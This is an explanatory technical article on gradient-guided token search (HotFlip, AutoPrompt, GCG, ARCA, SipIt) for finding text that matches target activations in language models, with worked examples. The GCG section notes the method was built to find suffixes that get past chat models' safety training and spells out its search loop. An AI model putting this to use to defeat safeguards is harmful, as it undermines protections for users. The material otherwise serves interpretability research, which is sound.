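# Gradient-guided token search for matching target activations in language models

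## Finding text that produces a given internal state

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, passes those numbers through many layers of computation, and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. People who study these models sometimes need to find a text that produces a chosen value inside the model. For example, they may want a text that activates one internal unit as strongly as possible, or one that reproduces an internal state they recorded earlier. Nobody can work out such a text by hand, so a program starts from some text, changes it a little at a time, and keeps the changes that bring the model's internal values closer to the target.

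Much of this work belongs to interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. Researchers usually study a part by running the model over a large collection of text and listing the passages that activate the part most, but this finds only passages in the collection. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) studied a unit in Pythia-12B (an open model with 12 billion parameters) that is active on "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Their search also found the misspelling "exmaple" and the doubled phrase "i.e. for example", which activates the unit even more strongly. Someone reading dataset examples would probably never have found that phrase.

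### From tokens to a hidden state

GPT-2, a 2019 model that remains a common test bed because it is small, processes text as tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and single bytes. A tokenizer splits the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" into six tokens, one per word, and each token has an identifying number.

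Each token's number only identifies its row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for each vocabulary token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each row holds 768 numbers. The model looks up the rows for the six tokens and adds to each a vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence. From then on, it works only with the resulting six vectors.

Twelve layers then modify these vectors. Each layer has two steps, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "sat" can then include information about the cat. The MLP works on each position separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Its value at one token position after one layer is a hidden state, so the six-token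 sentence has 12 × 6 = 72 hidden states.

Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its hidden state depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, as Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) note in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. The state at "sat" is the same whether the sentence continues "on the mat" or "in the rain". A search for text that matches a hidden state at the third position therefore has only three tokens to choose.

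### Neurons, directions, latents and steering vectors

A whole hidden state is hard to interpret, and most questions concern something smaller. The smallest unit is the neuron, an element of an MLP whose activation at a given position is a single number. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as a hidden state has entries. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer.

A concept need not line up with a single neuron, so *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) treats activations as a space in which each neuron is an axis and any combination of neurons is a vector, or direction. The dot product v · h of a direction v and a hidden state h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If v has length one, this is the projection of h onto v, which measures how far h extends in that direction. Directions matter especially in the residual stream, where the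 individual entries have no privileged status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior.

Researchers often take target directions from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to represent hidden states using a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature is called a latent. Its activation on a hidden state h is f(w · h + b), where the direction w and offset b are learned in training, and f is a function that leaves most latents at zero on any given input. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses autoencoders with about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One of those latents is active on the token "syn" and its spelling variants, and another is active on passages that describe magnets.

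A steering vector changes a hidden state, whereas neurons, directions and latents are ways of measuring it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes steering as adding a learned bias to the activations while the model runs. The common difference-of-means method averages the hidden states over one set of prompts, such as formal letters, and subtracts the average over a contrasting set, such as casual messages. Adding a multiple λ of the resulting vector v changes the hidden state h to h + λv, which should make the output more formal, but often does so only on average. Braun and colleagues built such vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had a net effect in the intended direction, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended. A text that perfectly reproduced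 a steered state would affect the output just as unreliably.

### The formal problem and its three versions

Let x be a sequence of n tokens, and let a(x) be the activation at a chosen layer and position when the model runs on x. The model's weights, the numbers that training has set, stay fixed. A loss L measures how far a(x) is from what the experimenter wants, and the problem is to find

x̂ = argmin L(a(x)), over all sequences x of n tokens from the vocabulary.

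Experimenters usually fix the number of tokens, n, in advance. Thompson and colleagues used 12, and Słowikowski and Majewski used 10. The target a(x) may be a single number or a whole hidden state. Three rather different tasks use the same formula.

The oldest objective is maximization, which seeks text that makes the activation of one neuron, projection or latent as large as possible. The loss is −a(x). High activations can show more clearly what a neuron responds to. In the Pythia neuron above, many unrelated prompts produce activations up to about 5, but nearly all the prompts above that level concern examples. A maximum exists because the vocabulary is finite and the length is fixed, but no practical test can confirm that a search has found it. The experimenter can only compare the result with other texts, usually the most activating passages from a large dataset.

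Reproducing a recorded hidden state is a stricter task. Someone runs the model on a prompt p, stores the vector r = h(p), and discards the prompt. The search then minimizes the squared distance ‖h(x) − r‖². An exact solution exists, since p itself brings the loss to zero, and in theory it is the only one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard GPT-type models, different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token.

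Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between the prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. It is easy to construct weights that give the two prompts different final states, which rules out the first possibility. Random initialization therefore misses the zero-volume set with probability one, and they show that a finite number of training steps cannot move the weights into it. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding weights or activations to a coarse grid can make different prompts produce the same state, and the theorem gives no minimum distance between the states of two different prompts.

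Even when only one prompt produces a given internal state, that prompt may be hard to find. The difficulty depends largely on how much the experimenter recorded. Nikolaou and colleagues give an efficient algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt from the hidden states at every position, but they leave to future work an efficient method that needs only the final state.

The remaining task is to find out whether ordinary text can put a model in the same state as steering, in which an experimenter changes the model's behaviour by adding a vector v to its activations. In the simplest case, the search aims at the layer that received the vector, so the target is h(p) + λv and the loss is again a squared distance. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that this loss almost surely cannot reach zero. Intuitively, only finitely many prompts fit in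 a model's context window, so the hidden states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For the loss to reach zero, shifting one of these points by the steering vector would have to land exactly on another.

The proof covers random vectors and difference-of-means vectors built from at least two prompts on each side. An experimenter could still force a match by setting the vector to the exact difference between two prompts' states, but Mishra and colleagues show that this match almost surely breaks at the next token position. Their theorem concerns exact equality, and they leave open how close a prompt's natural state can come to a steered one. That question is more useful for a search, because a text that came very close might serve an experimenter just as well. A nonzero final loss may therefore reflect a weak search, or it may be near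 the best that any text can do.

### Gradients, from images to text

The gradient of a loss gives a slope for each input number, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. Training a network uses this procedure to change the weights while the data stays fixed. The same procedure can search for an input to a trained network by changing the input instead of the weights.

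The idea came from work on images, which in turn took it from neuroscience. Neuroscientists look for the "preferred stimuli" that make a cell fire strongly, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) recount in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned this search into an optimization problem for artificial networks. They started from random pixels, followed the gradient to increase one unit's activation, and rescaled the image after each step so that the activation could not grow merely because the pixel values did. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, made the method famous by optimizing images from noise towards targets such as "banana". They found that it worked poorly unless they also required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in natural pictures. The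 technique became known as feature visualization. Olah and colleagues include in its history a 2015 method for reconstructing an image from a network's internal representation, which is the image counterpart of recovering a prompt from a hidden state. The approach was slower to reach text. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, optimized blends of words for small networks, and Thompson and colleagues later applied the approach to a large language model by searching over actual tokens.

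Text lagged behind images because a token cannot change slightly. A pixel's brightness can go from 0.50 to 0.51 and the result is still an image, but adding one to the identifying number of the token "cat" gives an unrelated token, because the numbering carries no meaning. Gradient descent can instead adjust the 768 numbers in the token's embedding, but the resulting vector is generally not a row of the embedding matrix, so no text corresponds to it.

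The gradient is still worth computing because it helps identify which replacements might help, but computing it requires the model's weights. Słowikowski and Majewski say their method needs the weights, the tokenizer and the embedding matrix. A commercial service that returns only text doesn't provide the internal values a search would have to match. Using another model's weights doesn't solve this when the target is a latent, because latents are specific to each model, as Cardoso and colleagues observe. Researchers outside the companies that own closed models therefore do this work on open ones.

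### The size of the search

Without gradients, the obvious approach is to try texts until one fits. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the number of sequences of 20 tokens is

50,257²⁰ ≈ 1.06 × 10⁹⁴.

A computer that tested a trillion token sequences every second for the age of the universe would get through about 4 × 10²⁹. Most sequences are gibberish, but a search for a strong activation cannot discard them, because gibberish may also produce one, as "i.e. for example" suggests.

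The search needs far fewer checks if someone has recorded the hidden states at all 20 positions. Since the first state depends only on the first token, SipIt can try vocabulary tokens there until one reproduces the recorded state, fix that token, and move to the second position. Recovering the whole text this way takes at most 20 × 50,257 checks, or about a million.

A single recorded state, or a neuron to maximize, does not allow this kind of token-by-token search. All 20 tokens may affect the target at once, and a wrong token early in the text can hide the benefit of a right one later. The natural alternative is to start with a complete text and improve it through swaps, each of which replaces the token at one position with another from the vocabulary. A 20-token text has 20 × 50,256 = 1,005,120 possible swaps. Running the model on all of them to choose a single swap would take about as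 much computation as SipIt's entire worst case. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) and related methods avoid most of that computation by using the gradient to shortlist swaps before the model tests any of them.

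## Ranking token swaps with a gradient

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, whereas a token swap makes the input jump from one row of the embedding matrix to another. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used gradients to estimate the effect of swaps anyway. It searched for the character change that would most increase the loss of a news classifier that read text one character at a time. In one story about a township's birthday, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the classifier's answer from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95%. GCG and related methods apply the same calculation to the tokens of a language model.

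### Deriving the estimate

Looking up a row in a table can't be differentiated, but as Cardoso and colleagues explain, a matrix multiplication gives the same result and can be. For GPT-2, token u is written as a one-hot vector with 50,257 entries, which has a 1 in the position for u and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix selects row u, which is the embedding e_u. The loss then has a derivative with respect to every entry of the one-hot vector, including the zeros.

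Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, where the current token is u. By the chain rule, the slope for the one-hot entry of any token w is e_w · g. Swapping u for v lowers u's entry from 1 to 0 and raises v's entry from 0 to 1, so the predicted change in the loss is

e_v · g − e_u · g = (e_v − e_u) · g.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives this first-order estimate in the form on the right. The vector e_v − e_u is the change from the old embedding to the new one, and the estimate assumes that the gradient at e_u stays constant over that change. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each embedding, but it is the same before and after the swap, so it cancels. A search that minimizes the loss looks for the swaps with the most negative estimates.

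One forward pass computes the loss, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every position. For a 20-token text in GPT-2, the gradients form a 20 × 768 table. Multiplying this table by the transposed embedding matrix gives 20 × 50,257 scores, and subtracting the current token's score at each position turns them into estimates for all of the roughly one million possible swaps. The subtraction matters only for comparing swaps at different positions, since it doesn't change the ranking within a position.

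All this takes about 770 million multiplications, less than half as many as GPT-2's twelve layers use to process the text once. Wallace and colleagues also found that the scoring step takes less computation than a forward pass in every model they studied.

The estimates are valid only for the current text. Attention connects the positions, so a swap at one position can change the gradients at the others. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recomputed the gradient after each change when searching for a combination of changes.

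### A worked example

In a toy model, the hidden state is just the token's embedding, which has two numbers. The target is (1, 0), and the loss is the squared distance to it. The current token, A, is at (0, 0), so the loss is 1. The two candidates are B at (1, 0), which matches the target exactly, and C at (3, 0), which lies well beyond it.

If e is the embedding and r is the target, the gradient of ‖e − r‖² is 2(e − r). At A, this is (−2, 0).

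| Swap | Jump | First-order estimate | Squared length of the jump | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | (1, 0) | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| A to C | (3, 0) | −6 | 9 | +3 |

The estimate favors C by a wide margin, although C raises the loss from 1 to 4 and B brings it to zero. In both rows, the true change equals the estimate plus the squared length of the jump. This is always the case for this loss. Writing δ for the jump e_v − e_u and expanding the square gives

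‖e_u + δ − r‖² − ‖e_u − r‖² = 2(e_u − r) · δ + ‖δ‖².

The first term on the right is the estimate, which omits ‖δ‖². Because ‖δ‖² is never negative, the estimate here is always too optimistic. The omitted term also grows faster than the estimate, since making a jump three times as long in the same direction triples the estimate but multiplies ‖δ‖² by nine.

The error matters more as the search approaches its target. If A were at (0.9, 0) instead, the slope would be shallower, and the estimated changes would shrink to −0.02 for B and −0.42 for C. The true changes would be −0.01 and +3.99, so the estimate would still rank C first even though C would now be an even worse choice. In this toy model, a swap can only help if its jump is shorter than twice the remaining distance to the target, and near the target very few tokens may be that close.

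A linear objective would not have this problem here. Suppose the experimenter wants the first number of the hidden state to be as large as possible, so the loss is minus that number. The gradient is then (−1, 0) everywhere. The estimates for the original A are −1 for B and −3 for C. Both are exactly right, and C is the better token.

### Long jumps through a curved network

In a real model, several layers lie between the embedding and the target activation. Even an objective that is linear in the activation, such as a projection onto a direction, is then a curved function of the embedding. A Taylor expansion gives the true change as

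δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms,

where the matrix H contains the second derivatives of the loss and describes how the slopes themselves change. In the toy model H is twice the identity matrix, so the second term is exactly ‖δ‖². In a real network it can have either sign, and a swap may therefore turn out much better than its estimate as well as much worse.

The first term dominates if the jump is short enough, but a short jump is impossible when no token lies nearby. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones et al., 2023) notes that first-order approximations get worse with distance. Its method, ARCA, places several random tokens at the position in turn, computes the gradient at each, and uses the average gradient to rank candidates. The paper compares ARCA with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that uses a single gradient at the current token. One test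 was to find prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the name of a given US senator. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%. With prompts restricted to lowercase tokens, the figures were 55% and 30%.

Since the output was fixed in advance, averaging was the main difference between the two rankings, so the result is indirect evidence that the gradient at the current token predicts the loss at distant tokens poorly. Averaging doesn't fully solve this, because the ranking still relies on a linear approximation. In the original toy example, the gradients at A, B and C are (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (4, 0), and their average is (0.67, 0). The predicted change for C is +2, so the search correctly rejects it. But the predicted change for B is +0.67, so the perfect token also looks worse than no swap.

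The length of an embedding also affects its score. The dot product e_v · g is the length of e_v times the length of g times the cosine of the angle between them, so for a given angle, doubling the length of the embedding doubles the score. Tokens with long embeddings tend to rank near the top or bottom, and a token with an unusual embedding may reach the top of the shortlist for reasons largely unrelated to the target.

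This is easy to miss in the one-hot form of the calculation, where every swap has the same length, √2. Ebrahimi and colleagues corrected for length so that they could compare insertions with single flips. Inserting a character shifts all the later characters in the word, so their method treats an insertion as a series of N flips and divides the estimate by √(2N). This correction doesn't account for differences between embeddings.

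### How well the estimate predicts real changes

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate directly, using sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B as targets. They chose 50 latents that ranged evenly from easy to hard. For each latent, they had already run GCG on six prompts in parallel, and they took the prompts that ended with the highest and lowest activation. They replayed the saved course of each search and generated 128 new candidate swaps, half from the gradient's shortlist of 1,024 tokens and half from the model's own predictions of likely tokens, without using the gradient. They recorded which swaps raised the activation and where the gradient had ranked them.

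Within the shortlist, rank barely predicted whether a swap would raise the activation. Improvements were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 places, so a token near the bottom was about as likely to help as one near the top. Rank was a better predictor of the size of the gain, and the top places accounted for a disproportionate share of the total. The estimate was noisy, but it occasionally placed an exceptionally good swap near the top.

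The gradient seems reasonably good at separating promising tokens from unpromising ones, but poor at ordering the promising ones. Even the last token on the shortlist ranks in the top 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Cardoso and colleagues also tried drawing tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, and in that test the better-ranked ones did produce more of the improvements.

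The gradient made a different kind of error on swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It ranked many of the helpful ones high but put a second group of them at the very bottom. Most of this second group were punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient consistently undervalued. A search that relied on the gradient alone would almost never try them.

Other recent measurements come from attribution patching, an interpretability method that uses the same formula inside the network. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one internal activation with its value from a different prompt, reruns the rest of the model, and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change as δ · g, where δ is now the difference between the two activations. It needs far fewer forward passes, and researchers can check its estimates against the results of actual patches.

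*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides the closest comparison with token swaps. It tested attribution patching on the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small. Before the first layer, the residual stream is the token's embedding plus its position vector, so patching it there amounts to swapping the token. Researchers already knew that attribution patching's estimates were especially poor in the residual stream, and they suspected layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard length. Because of this rescaling, a small change along the vector's own direction has no effect, so the gradient in that direction is zero, even though a large change along it can reverse the vector. But the estimates were no more accurate in versions of GPT-2 without layer normalization, so the curvature that makes them inaccurate must come largely from elsewhere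 in the network.

Reliability also varies widely between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the estimated and measured effects of patching internal activations in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rank correlations, which matter more for a shortlist, were 0.972 and 0.097. Because the study used robot controllers and patched activations rather than swapping tokens, its numbers don't carry over to token search in text models. The results still suggest that anyone who runs a gradient-guided search on an unfamiliar model should first compare the estimated and real changes for a few hundred random swaps.

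Adding the missing second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, is one way to correct the estimate, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction of this kind for patching. It is less attractive for token swaps because computing the term for a single swap takes additional passes through the model, while one forward pass on the swapped text gives the exact answer.

A cheaper remedy is to penalize long jumps. SipIt, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues use to recover a prompt one token at a time, doesn't rank tokens by the dot product. It keeps a continuous vector at the unknown position, moves it a short step against the gradient, and tries the untested token whose embedding is nearest. If the vector starts at e_u and the step size is γ, then ranking tokens by their distance from the new point is equivalent to ranking them by

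δ · g + ‖δ‖² / (2γ).

This is the first-order estimate plus a penalty for the squared length of the jump. In the toy example, a step size of ½ makes the expression equal to the true change, and B ranks first.

The nearest-token ranking works very well in SipIt's setting. On 10-token prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues found each correct token after trying, on average, 0.19% of the vocabulary in Mistral 7B (roughly 60 tokens) and 0.21% in Llama 3.1 8B (roughly 270). On 20-token prompts in GPT-2, using the gradient instead of a random order cut the average time from 3,890 seconds to 28. But SipIt has a much easier problem than GCG, since it already has all the earlier tokens, and it updates its gradient during the search. Its results show that gradients can be very informative about the right token, but they don't show whether this holds when most of the text is still wrong.

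### Why searches re-test the shortlist

Ebrahimi and colleagues relied on the gradient's estimates rather than testing every candidate. They chose among combinations of character changes by adding up the estimated gains, recomputing the gradient after each change. This misled their news classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when they required it to be 90% confident in the wrong answer. Overshooting did no harm because any large increase in the loss was enough.

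Errors in the gradient estimate matter more when the goal is to match a target activation. AutoPrompt, GCG and ARCA use the estimate only to shortlist swaps, then run the model on some or all of the shortlist and compare the actual losses. Wallace and colleagues had already done this in 2019, scoring the best few candidates at each position by their actual loss.

The shortlisted swaps need testing partly because their estimates are less reliable than the estimates as a whole. If every estimate has some error, the lowest out of a million will include some excellent swaps, but also many ordinary ones whose errors happened to be large and favorable. In the toy model, C ranks first because its long jump makes its error so large. A forward pass on each candidate would give losses of 0 for B and 4 for C, so the search would choose B.

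Exact tests are practical because the search needs so few of them. Testing 500 swaps in the 20-token GPT-2 text takes 500 forward passes, about one for every 2,000 possible swaps. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) takes a similar approach to patching. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error in the estimates, so measuring a few effects exactly could remove much of it.

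Re-testing removes bad swaps from the shortlist, but it can't recover good swaps that the gradient ranked too low to include, such as the punctuation tokens in Gemma. A longer shortlist helps a little, but it requires either more forward passes or testing a smaller fraction of the candidates. Drawing some candidates from the model's own predictions adds tokens that the gradient would have missed.

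## The search loops of AutoPrompt, GCG and ARCA

AutoPrompt, GCG and ARCA all repeatedly use gradients to shortlist token swaps, test some of them and keep the best. They differ in which token positions they search and which swaps they test.

| | Positions considered in one step | Where the gradient comes from | Swaps tested on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | One | The current token | The top of that position's shortlist |
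| GCG | All | The current tokens | A random sample from all the shortlists |
| ARCA | One, in order | Random tokens placed at that position | The top of that position's shortlist |

All three originally aimed at a model's output, and their steps are easiest to follow in that form.

### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) built *AutoPrompt* to find out what masked language models, which fill in blanks in a text, have learned before they are trained for a particular task. One test was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each input consisted of a review, a few adjustable tokens called triggers, which were the same for every review, and a blank. The search looked for triggers that would make the model fill the blank with a word like "marvelous" after a positive review and a negative word after a negative one.

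1. Fill the trigger positions with placeholder tokens.
2. Take one trigger position. On a batch of training examples, compute the gradient of the correct labels' log-probability with respect to the embedding at that position.
3. Score every vocabulary token with the first-order estimate and shortlist the k best.
4. Put each of the k tokens in the position in turn, run the model on a second batch of examples, and keep the token that makes the correct labels most probable.
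5. Measure the new prompt on held-out examples and return to step 2. At the end, output the prompt that did best on the held-out examples at any point in the search.

Shin and colleagues used three to six triggers for film reviews and set k to 10 or 100. The best triggers for RoBERTa, a masked model with 355 million parameters, were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The model classified 91% of reviews correctly with these triggers and 85% with the handwritten phrase "this movie was".

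Each step can improve only the token at its selected position. If that token is already good, the step achieves little, even if swaps at other positions would help a lot.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built GCG to attack safety training by finding a suffix that makes a chat model begin its reply with a chosen string. Nothing in the loop depends on that purpose. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) lists its steps for a 20-token text, with k and the search width B both set to 256:

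1. Start with any text of n tokens.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative first-order estimates.
4. Make B copies of the current text. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on all B copies and compute their losses.
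6. Replace the current text with the copy that has the lowest loss, and return to step 2.

For a 20-token text in GPT-2, with k = 256 and a search width of 512, one step tests about 487 of the 1,005,120 possible single swaps. The shortlists keep 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, or about one in 196. The step draws 512 candidates from these, an average of 25.6 per position, but the draws are independent, so a few coincide. It then applies one of the tested swaps to the text.

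A GCG step has a slightly under 10% chance of testing the best swap on the shortlists and about a 63% chance of testing at least one of the ten best. So a step tends to find a good change but rarely the best one, and missing the best one matters less when the search takes hundreds of steps.

With the same 512 tests, AutoPrompt would try the top 512 tokens at a single position. Zou and colleagues found that GCG did much better than AutoPrompt when both tested the same number of candidates per step. One likely reason is that GCG tries every position at each step, so it is unlikely to get stuck with a bad one. Cardoso and colleagues found that a token's rank within the shortlist barely predicts whether it will help, so sampling at random also loses less than it seems to.

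Step 6 accepts the best copy even if it is worse than the current text, so the loss can rise. Some versions prevent this, such as the GCG variant in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), which keeps the current text when no candidate improves on it. Others, such as AutoPrompt, let the loss rise but save the best text found so far. Without either safeguard, the last text of a run may be worse than an earlier one.

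GCG also gives every position the same number of shortlist places and the same chance of selection. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) instead builds one shortlist of the 200 best position-token pairs for the whole text. It then draws positions in proportion to the size of their gradients, so most tests are at positions where the loss is most sensitive. Unlike GCG's separate shortlists, a pooled shortlist requires subtracting the current token's score at each position.

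### ARCA

Jones and colleagues built ARCA to audit language models for unexpected behavior by searching for a prompt and an output together, such as a French prompt that the model completes in English. Their objective therefore has two parts. One part scores the pair of texts, for example by how French the prompt is and how English the output is. The other is the log-probability that the model gives the output after the prompt. ARCA maximizes the sum:

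1. Fill all the prompt and output positions with random tokens.
2. At the first position, place 32 random vocabulary tokens in turn, compute the gradient of the objective at each, and average the 32 gradients.
3. Score every vocabulary token by the dot product of its embedding with the average gradient. If the position belongs to the output, add the exact log-probability of the token given everything before it.
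4. Compute the true objective for the 32 tokens with the highest scores, and put the best of them in the position.
5. Stop if the model really does complete the prompt with the output and the score passes a threshold. Otherwise move on to the next position. After the last position, start again from the first, for up to 50 passes.

The averaging in step 2 works because ARCA only compares tokens at the same position. The first-order estimate of g(v) from a random token u is g(u) + (e_v − e_u) · ∇g(u), where g is the objective as a function of the token at that position. Only the term e_v · ∇g(u) depends on the candidate v, so the other terms don't affect the ranking.

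As a result, ARCA's ranking of the vocabulary depends on the other tokens but not on the one already at the position. The 32 tokens it tests may not include the current one, so, like GCG, it can replace a token with a worse one.

The exact term in step 3 corrects a different problem, which is that the gradient at an output position doesn't measure how probable a new token would be there. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so the embedding at a position influences only the predictions for later tokens. The gradient therefore shows only how a new token would change the probability of what follows. At the last output position nothing follows, so the gradient of the output's log-probability is zero. One forward pass on the text before an output position gives the missing probability for every vocabulary token.

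This term makes a large difference when the output can change. In the search for French or German prompts with English completions, AutoPrompt found none and ARCA found some, including "lieu chef tenant axe", which GPT-2 completed with "to the head". When the output is fixed, as in the senators test, the exact term has no effect.

### Replacing the output loss with an activation loss

An output loss has the form L(x) = −log p(y | x), where y is the text the model should produce after x. To match a recorded hidden state r, the search instead minimizes ‖h(x) − r‖², the squared distance between r and the hidden state h(x) that x produces. The forward pass doesn't need to include y, and it can stop at r's layer because later layers can't affect the loss.

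A text can match a model's outputs without matching its internal state. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) generated 100 texts from a prompt such as "Describe the star formation process" and used GCG to find another prompt that made those texts as probable as possible. GCG found a garbled string ending in "of stars efect". The divergence from the original prompt's output distribution, which is zero when the distributions are identical, was 4.4 for the garbled prompt and 16.3 for GPT-4's more sensible guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The search objective constrains hidden states only through their effect on the output, and many different states may have nearly the same effect.

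Other researchers have used GCG to target vectors. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) used it to look for prompts that might have produced a given image. The loss measured the distance between the prompt's vector and the image's vector in CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same vector space. Earlier the same year, Thompson and colleagues had applied the GCG loop to neurons and directions inside a language model. Their method requires only that the target be differentiable with respect to the one-hot token vectors. It keeps a population of texts and adds a fluency penalty, a loss term that grows as the text's probability under the model falls. With one text and no penalty, it is the same as GCG.

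*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) compares the two kinds of loss most directly. Akar searched for a suffix with the same effect as a steering vector that makes a model answer in German. One search used GCG with an output loss, targeting a reply that began "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). The other also used GCG's search, but with the squared distance to the steered hidden states as the loss. Both searches optimized 20 tokens for 250 steps, separately for each of 30 English prompts.

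With the activation loss, Gemma 2 2B answered in German on 86.7% of the prompts, compared with 36.7% for the output loss. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 96.7% and 83.3%. Adding the steering vector directly to Gemma at the same layers and positions gave 90%, so the suffixes worked nearly as well as the vector they were meant to imitate. Akar tried only one German opening for the output loss, and a different one might have worked better.

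The choice of position matters because causal attention prevents tokens after the target position from affecting the target activation. If the target is at position 12 of a 20-token text, the gradients for the last eight tokens are zero and their shortlists are arbitrary. GCG would still draw positions from the whole text and waste about 205 of its 512 tests. AutoPrompt and ARCA would waste every step they took at those eight positions. Searching only the tokens up to and including the target position avoids this.

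Shin and colleagues noted a similar constraint on their own method. A masked model can use text on both sides of a blank, but in a model with causal attention, the token to predict has to come last. Akar dealt with this constraint by reading the hidden states at the fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the chat model's reply. These tokens come after the suffix, so every suffix token can affect their hidden states.

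GCG needs no further changes, but AutoPrompt does need more, because its original loop measures triggers on batches of examples. With a single target state there are no batches, so the same text and position always give the same shortlist and the same best swap. If no position has a useful swap on its shortlist, AutoPrompt cannot improve further, whereas GCG can draw a different sample from its shortlists at the next step.

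Batches are needed again if one set of tokens has to work in many contexts. Akar tested this by optimizing one suffix for 20 prompts at once, summing their losses and gradients. On 30 new prompts, the shared suffix produced German answers 73% of the time in Gemma 2 2B, 80% in Qwen3-1.7B and 97% in Llama 3.2 3B.

ARCA needs no output positions when it searches for a match to a target activation, and it stops once the loss is within a set tolerance. At each position, it computes the gradient of ‖h(x) − r‖² at 32 random tokens and averages the gradients, using the same averaging as the original algorithm.

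The exact term normally disappears. A hidden state doesn't depend on how probable the model finds the tokens that produced it, so the loss contains no token probabilities. They return only with a fluency penalty. If λ sets the penalty's strength, ARCA can rank candidates v at position i by

e_v · ḡ − λ log p(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where lower is better. Here ḡ is the average gradient of the activation loss and of the penalty on later tokens. The second term is the penalty on v itself, which one forward pass gives for the whole vocabulary. Anyone who adapts ARCA's published pseudocode has to add this term, because the pseudocode sets it to zero for prompt tokens.

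GCG can compute the fluency term separately too. Thompson and colleagues thought this would probably make the penalty more reliable, but they kept the term in the gradient to avoid tuning another setting.

### Changing several tokens at once

Each step in these loops changes at most one token, so the search can miss two changes that help only in combination. Suppose a latent is active on "San Francisco" and the text contains "New York". The latent may be inactive on both "San York" and "New Francisco", in which case neither swap alone would increase its activation, even though making both would.

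This affects the shortlist as well. Suppose the hidden state is the sum of two tokens' values, the vocabulary contains tokens worth 0, 3 and −2, and the target is 1. The text starts as (0, 0), with a squared error of 1. Changing one token to 3 raises the error to 4, and changing one to −2 raises it to 9. Changing both, to (3, −2), reduces the error to zero. The gradient at the start is −2, so the first-order estimates of the change in error are −6 for the token worth 3 and +4 for the token worth −2. With a shortlist of one token per position, the search would never test −2.

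A search that never accepts a worse text would stay at (0, 0) forever. The original GCG loop would accept (3, 0), because it takes the best candidate even when the loss rises. The gradient there is +4, which puts −2 at the top of both shortlists, and the next step reaches (3, −2). Accepting a worse text helps here, but in a real model it may just as easily move the search away from a good text.

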